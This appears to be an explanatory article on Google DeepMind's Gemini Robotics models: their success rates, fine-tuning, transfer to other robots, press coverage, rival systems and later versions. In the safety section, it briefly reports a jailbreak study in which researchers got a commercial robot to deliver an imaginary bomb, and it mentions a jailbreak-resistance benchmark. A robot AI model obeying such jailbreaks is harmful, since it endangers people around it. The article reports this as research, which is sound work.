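|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoop nuts into a salad | 100% | 90% | 65% | 60% |
| Pack a lunch box | 100% | 0% | 35% | 20% |
| Play a game of cards | 90% | 15% | 65% | 85% |
| Spell a word with tiles | 83% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Add peas with tongs | 55% | 40% | 20% | 75% |
| Fold an origami fox | 45% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
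| Average | 79% | 24% | 33% | 40% |

Packing the lunch box is the most impressive result. The robot slid a slice of bread into a narrow plastic bag, zipped it, and put it in the lunch bag with an energy bar. It then put grapes in a container, closed the lid, placed the container in the lunch bag and zipped the lunch bag up. This took more than two minutes, and a mistake at any stage could have spoiled the attempt.

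Twenty successes in twenty trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). A robot that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The starting arrangements also resembled those in the demonstrations, and the robot might do worse with another brand of lunch bag.

The robot was much less reliable at origami, completing the fox in nine of 20 attempts. The task takes four precise folds, and even a small error can make the paper impossible to fold correctly. The average progress score across all 20 attempts was 0.55, so the 11 failed attempts must have averaged about 0.18, less than the 0.25 given for completing the first fold.

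In the spelling game, the robot looked at a picture and moved letter tiles to spell a three-letter word. It spelled the word correctly for all six printed pictures and four of six hand-drawn sketches, though its fine-tuning data included no hand-drawn sketches. No baseline spelled more than one word in 12 trials. Knowledge from Gemini is clearly useful here, because the robot has to recognize what a drawing shows and know how to spell it.

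A much simpler system can do just as well when a task mainly requires handling objects. The single-task diffusion policy beat Gemini Robotics on the tongs task and nearly matched it on the card task.

#### What the fine-tuning contributed

The developers also trained Gemini Robotics from scratch on the specialized demonstrations, without the general robot data, and it had a success rate of 0% on all six tasks. The simple diffusion policy learned several of the tasks from the same demonstrations, so the data contained enough information for at least a small model. The developers concluded that the large model first needs the physical common sense it gets from training on many other tasks.

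Like origami and lunch packing, the spelling with tiles shown in the launch videos matches a task from this specialized stage. Packing a snack into a Ziploc bag is the first step of the lunch-box task. The developers published no success rates for tic-tac-toe, wiping the whiteboard or the slam dunk, and did not say which version of the model performed these tasks.

Fine-tuning on this scale takes a lot of work. If a lunch-box demonstration lasts about two minutes, 2,000 of them take nearly 70 hours to record, before anyone discards the bad ones.

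Shorter tasks need far fewer demonstrations. The developers took eight steps from the long tasks, such as closing the container or making the first origami fold, and fine-tuned the general model on 5, 20 or 100 demonstrations of each. With at most 100 demonstrations, it succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of the eight steps, including two on which it succeeded every time. Recording that many demonstrations takes between 15 minutes and an hour. Each result comes from ten trials. The baselines needed fewer demonstrations to learn to pour lettuce, and π0 was slightly better at drawing a card and squeezing out salad dressing. Gemini Robotics did better on the harder steps, including the first fold.

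This may matter more than the origami to anyone hoping to use such a robot. An hour of demonstrations is a reasonable amount of time to teach a robot one new step, but a 70% success rate would be too low for most jobs, and errors add up in tasks with many steps.

### Transfer to other robots

The developers also fine-tuned the model for two types of robot that were absent from its original robot data. On one, a pair of Franka arms, they ran 20 trials of each of four industrial tasks. The robot had to hang a roll of tape on a hook, push a British plug into a socket, stretch a rubber belt around pulleys and fit a stiffer timing belt, which took a pull of about 40 newtons, roughly the weight of four litres of water.

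Under familiar conditions, Gemini Robotics succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 60% for diffusion policies trained for the individual tasks. Its advantage was larger when the developers changed the scene. With a new background, different lighting or extra objects, its progress score was 0.50, compared with 0.22 for the diffusion policies. With new objects or positions, the scores were 0.44 and 0.21.

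The developers took this as a sign that robustness learned on ALOHA 2 carries over to another robot. Gemini Robotics did hold up better than the baseline in the changed conditions, but its success rate fell to about 25%.

There is less evidence for Apollo, the humanoid. *Gemini Robotics* includes pictures of it packing a lunch bag, and the developers described its adaptation as part of preliminary experiments. They did not give a separate success rate for Apollo or say how many demonstrations either new robot required.

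## Press reaction and comparison with rival and later robot models

The first reports appeared on the day of the launch, based on the videos and a press briefing. Parada and Kanishka Rao, who led the work on the model, spoke at the briefing. Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* highlighted the slam dunk and the moving bowl, and described earlier efforts to combine language models with robots as "far more limited". It gave the example of Moxie, a children's robot that could talk but not do physical tasks. RT-2 or π0 would have been a harder comparison, because both could already move objects on instruction.

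MIT Technology Review's reporter found the robots slow and a little clumsy, but was impressed that they could adapt on the fly. Jan Liphardt, a Stanford bioengineering professor who founded the robot software company OpenMind, told the magazine that the work was part of a growing excitement about robots that are more interactive and learn more easily.

The Financial Times sought comments from two other roboticists for *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Models In Race To Make Robots Useful* (2025). One of them, Ken Goldberg, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called the launch an exciting development and thought one of its most novel aspects was that the models ran smoothly in the cloud. He added that "much remains to be done before general-purpose robots are ready for adoption".

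The other was Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who also heads robotics research at the Toyota Research Institute, a competitor that was developing similar robots. Tedrake called the results "pretty compelling evidence" that a stronger VLM makes a robot better at handling objects. However, the tests had not isolated the VLM's contribution.

Rao's claims went beyond the published measurements. He told the Financial Times that Gemini Robotics was "twice as general as our previous best models", but the technical report included no earlier Google model among its baselines. Wired's article, which EMEA Tribune republished as *Google’s Gemini Robotics AI Model Reaches Into the Physical World*, reported that the model could control different robots in hundreds of scenarios not included in its training. The largest generalization test in the technical report had only 85 tasks.

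### Origami, staged demonstrations and safety

Some coverage suggested that the robot could fold origami simply on request. Ars Technica's article, republished by Creative Collaboration as *Google’s new robot AI can fold delicate origami* (2025), said the robot could use its knowledge of origami to follow a command such as "fold an origami fox." TechSpot reported that the researchers had not needed to program this ability manually.

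That is true in the narrow sense that nobody wrote code for each fold, but the robot had learned the folds from thousands of demonstrations, and a spoken request could only start them.

Ars Technica was more cautious about robot demonstrations in general, recalling that Tesla had admitted using remote human control for several Optimus robots at an event in October 2024. It did not suggest that Google DeepMind had done the same, but warned that tests in controlled settings do not establish how a robot will perform elsewhere.

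Axios was the most alarmed. Its reporter called the launch "a dangerous inflection point" and worried about robots in policing and the military taking actions that nobody had programmed. Asked about military use, Google said it was building for general purposes and not for that market. This did not rule out military use by others.

Wired raised a more specific danger. In December 2024, roboticists at the University of Pennsylvania tried jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, on several commercial robots and got a wheeled one to deliver an imaginary bomb. None of the robots used Google DeepMind's technology, but a robot running Gemini could face the same kind of attack. Google DeepMind released a test for such attacks, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, in November 2026. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, gives resistance rates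 of 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2 and 99.5% for the newer Gemini 4 Argon.

Parada told reporters at the briefing that the work was at an early stage, that robots might take years to become much more capable, and that these robots did not learn as they worked. She also said Google DeepMind had no firm plans to commercialize or deploy the technology.

### π0, Helix and GR00T N1

Gemini Robotics had several rivals. A columnist at BGR wrote that Helix, an AI model that the humanoid maker Figure had announced in February 2025, could already handle unfamiliar objects. Several founders of Physical Intelligence, which developed the rival model π0, had worked on Google's earlier robots. Nvidia released GR00T N1, a model for humanoids, six days after Google DeepMind's launch.

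All four systems combine a VLM with a part that produces fast movements. In Helix, a 7-billion-parameter VLM interprets the scene seven to nine times a second. It passes a compressed summary to an 80-million-parameter network, which adjusts the robot's joints 200 times a second. Both models run on the robot. GR00T N1 pairs a VLM with an action module that turns noise into movements, much as π0 does.

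| | Gemini Robotics | π0 | Helix | GR00T N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Mostly in the cloud, with a decoder on the robot's computer | On one workstation graphics card | On graphics chips inside the robot | On one graphics card |
| Robot data | Thousands of hours, mostly from ALOHA 2 | About 10,000 hours from seven robot configurations | About 500 hours | Recordings from real and simulated robots, plus videos of people |
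| Robots | ALOHA 2, Franka arms, Apollo | One-armed, two-armed and wheeled robots | Upper body of Figure's humanoid | Fourier GR-1 humanoid and simulated robots |
| Tasks shown | Origami, lunch packing, slam dunk | Folding laundry, clearing tables, assembling boxes | Two robots putting away groceries | Moving objects, passing them between hands |
| Weights | Closed | Public | Closed | Public |

Running in the cloud lets Google DeepMind use a model too large for a robot's own computer. Figure accepted a limit on model size so that its robots would not depend on a network connection. That independence would benefit a humanoid walking around a house or factory more than an arm bolted to a laboratory table.

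The companies also handled the shortage of robot data differently. Google DeepMind collected data by running its robot fleet for a year. Nvidia used simulation to generate 780,000 recordings in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. Simulation is far cheaper, but it reproduces friction and soft materials imperfectly, which matters a great deal when a robot folds cloth or closes a bag.

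#### Why the success rates do not give a ranking

Nvidia reported an average success rate of 76.8% for GR00T N1 on a real humanoid, close to the 79% that Gemini Robotics averaged on its six specialized tasks. The results are hard to compare because the tests used different robots, tasks, starting arrangements and amounts of fine-tuning. Nvidia's tasks included putting an object in a drawer and closing it, while Google DeepMind's included folding an origami fox. Gemini Robotics' success rate also varied widely between tests.

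Nvidia and Google DeepMind each compared their model with diffusion policies they had trained on their own data. GR00T N1 beat Nvidia's policies by 76.8% to 46.4%, and Gemini Robotics beat Google DeepMind's single-task policies by 79% to 40%. The margins don't reliably show which model is better, because a larger one may only reflect weaker diffusion policies or harder tasks. Figure published videos of Helix without success rates.

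A fair ranking would test the models on the same robot and tasks, with the same preparation, and preferably with scorers who did not know which model they were judging. No independent laboratory appears to have published such a comparison of Gemini Robotics or its successors with rival models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and compare π0 and GR00T N1, but including a Gemini model requires access from Google DeepMind.

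### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested how well π0.5, the successor to π0, generalized to three homes that were absent from its training data, a setting that the Gemini Robotics launch had not attempted. A wheeled two-armed robot running the model had to tidy kitchens and bedrooms, for example by putting dishes in the sink or clothes in a laundry basket. Some of these jobs took 10 to 15 minutes.

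The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in around 100 homes. Physical Intelligence combined these with data from other robots, web images and spoken guidance from people. In its tests, the model performed better when trained on more homes. With about 100 homes, it did nearly as well as a model that had also trained on data from the test environment.

This is better evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar places than a test with a new tablecloth on an ALOHA table. It also suggests that variety in the robot data matters, as well as general knowledge from the web. However, the household tasks were less delicate than origami, three homes are a small sample, and π0.5 still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were hard to open.

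### A local model and skills shared between robots

Google DeepMind addressed the dependence on the cloud three months after the launch. Its *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), dated 24 June, describes a VLA that runs locally and builds on Gemma, Google's family of smaller open models. According to TechYes, the developers trained it only on ALOHA robots, then adapted it to Apollo and a pair of Franka arms. Parada said the version that ran partly in the cloud was still more powerful, and called the local one "a starter model" or an option for places with poor connectivity.

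Trusted testers also received software for evaluating and fine-tuning the local model, a first for a Google DeepMind VLA. This let them teach it new tasks themselves, though the weights were not public.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5*, released on 25 September 2025, addressed another weakness of the March model, which needed fine-tuning for each new body. Google DeepMind reported that the new VLA could transfer motions between robots without being specialized for each one. Tasks taught only to ALOHA 2 also worked on Apollo and the Franka arms. The model could reason in words before moving and break long tasks into shorter segments.

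Google DeepMind's chart for *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives progress scores of 0.83 for familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 for new instructions and 0.70 for new tasks. The model did better than the March model in every category, including new movements, where it scored lowest. The results are encouraging for the launch's claim of generality, but a robot with a progress score of 0.70 on new tasks may fully complete far fewer than 70% of them.

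### Gemini Robotics 2 and the difficulty of using fingers

Earlier Gemini models had controlled only the upper body of a humanoid. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can also make it walk, crouch and balance. In the main demonstration, a person asks Apptronik's Apollo 2 to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes it to the shelves and puts it in the bin. Parada acknowledged that the robots still needed to be faster.

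Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* compiled the company's results. The same trained model controlled both Apollo 2, with two types of hand, and a pair of Franka arms with two-fingered grippers.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
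| | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Ziploc bag task | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Franka arms, grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Gather varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The success rates for the SharpaWave hands are all multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 trials per task. If there were 25 trials, the 40% rate for the Ziploc bag means ten successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 61%. Unscrewing a bulb was probably easier than screwing one in because the thread is already aligned.

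Humanoid Guide interpreted these results as evidence of a widening gap between reliable grippers and fragile humanlike hands. That may be right, but the two were tested on different tasks, and a single set of results cannot show whether a gap is growing. The 40% result for the Ziploc bag also doesn't indicate that the models had become worse since the lunch-box trials of March 2025, because those trials used grippers and a version fine-tuned for the task.

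Rao was cautious about these results. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that he considered true dexterity a distant goal and said robots learned far less efficiently than people, who can adjust after one or two mistakes.

Google DeepMind also claimed that its new local model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, could adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports results for two robots introduced only during fine-tuning. On the SO101, a small low-cost arm, the new model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% with more data per task, while the first local model reached only 6.7%. On a Dexmate robot, the new model reached 75.6% and the old one 33.3%.

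This is a large improvement in how quickly a model can learn to use a new body. But a robot that fails almost half the time after adaptation is not ready for work. The same model card also lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints among the model's limitations.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and the Mercedes-Benz trial

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next VLA on 10 November 2026, just over three months later. Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. The company reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than its earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and movements 20% to 30% faster.

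*谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report by 智东西, makes clear that the increases in success rate are relative. A 100% increase means that the rate doubled, perhaps from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. The report also gives absolute success rates for some tasks, which rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a black toolbox, from 29% to 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

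Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page advertises "human-level dexterity". In July, Parada had said the company was still working towards that. The new results show fast progress, but the model failed to sweep rubbish into a dustpan in almost half of all attempts, which is below normal human dexterity.

The most practical test took place at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Mercedes-Benz had invested in Apptronik, and its production chief, Jörg Burzer, had told WardsAuto that the company wanted to give robots repetitive and hazardous tasks. In the trial, Apollo 2 took loose metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve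 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the work as a proof of concept.

A 96% success rate on a real production line is far more relevant to industry than a slam dunk, but the practical value of that figure depends on what counts as one success. If it applies to each bracket and errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of ten brackets correctly only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), compared with 96% if it applies to each completed container. 凤凰网科技 noted that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the speed of the line. A factory would also need to know how often a person had to step in.

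### Who can use the models now

Developers can use Gemini Robotics ER 2 through Google AI Studio, but access to the VLAs remains restricted. Google DeepMind offers Gemini Robotics 2.5 to its robotics partners and the local model to trusted testers. The Next Web reported more than 100 trusted testers, compared with the four robot makers that Parada had named in March 2025. Google DeepMind's partners include Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots.

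Physical Intelligence has published the weights of π0 and π0.5, and Nvidia has published those of GR00T N1, so a university laboratory can run and modify these rival models on its own robots without asking their developers. Figure keeps Helix only for its own humanoids.
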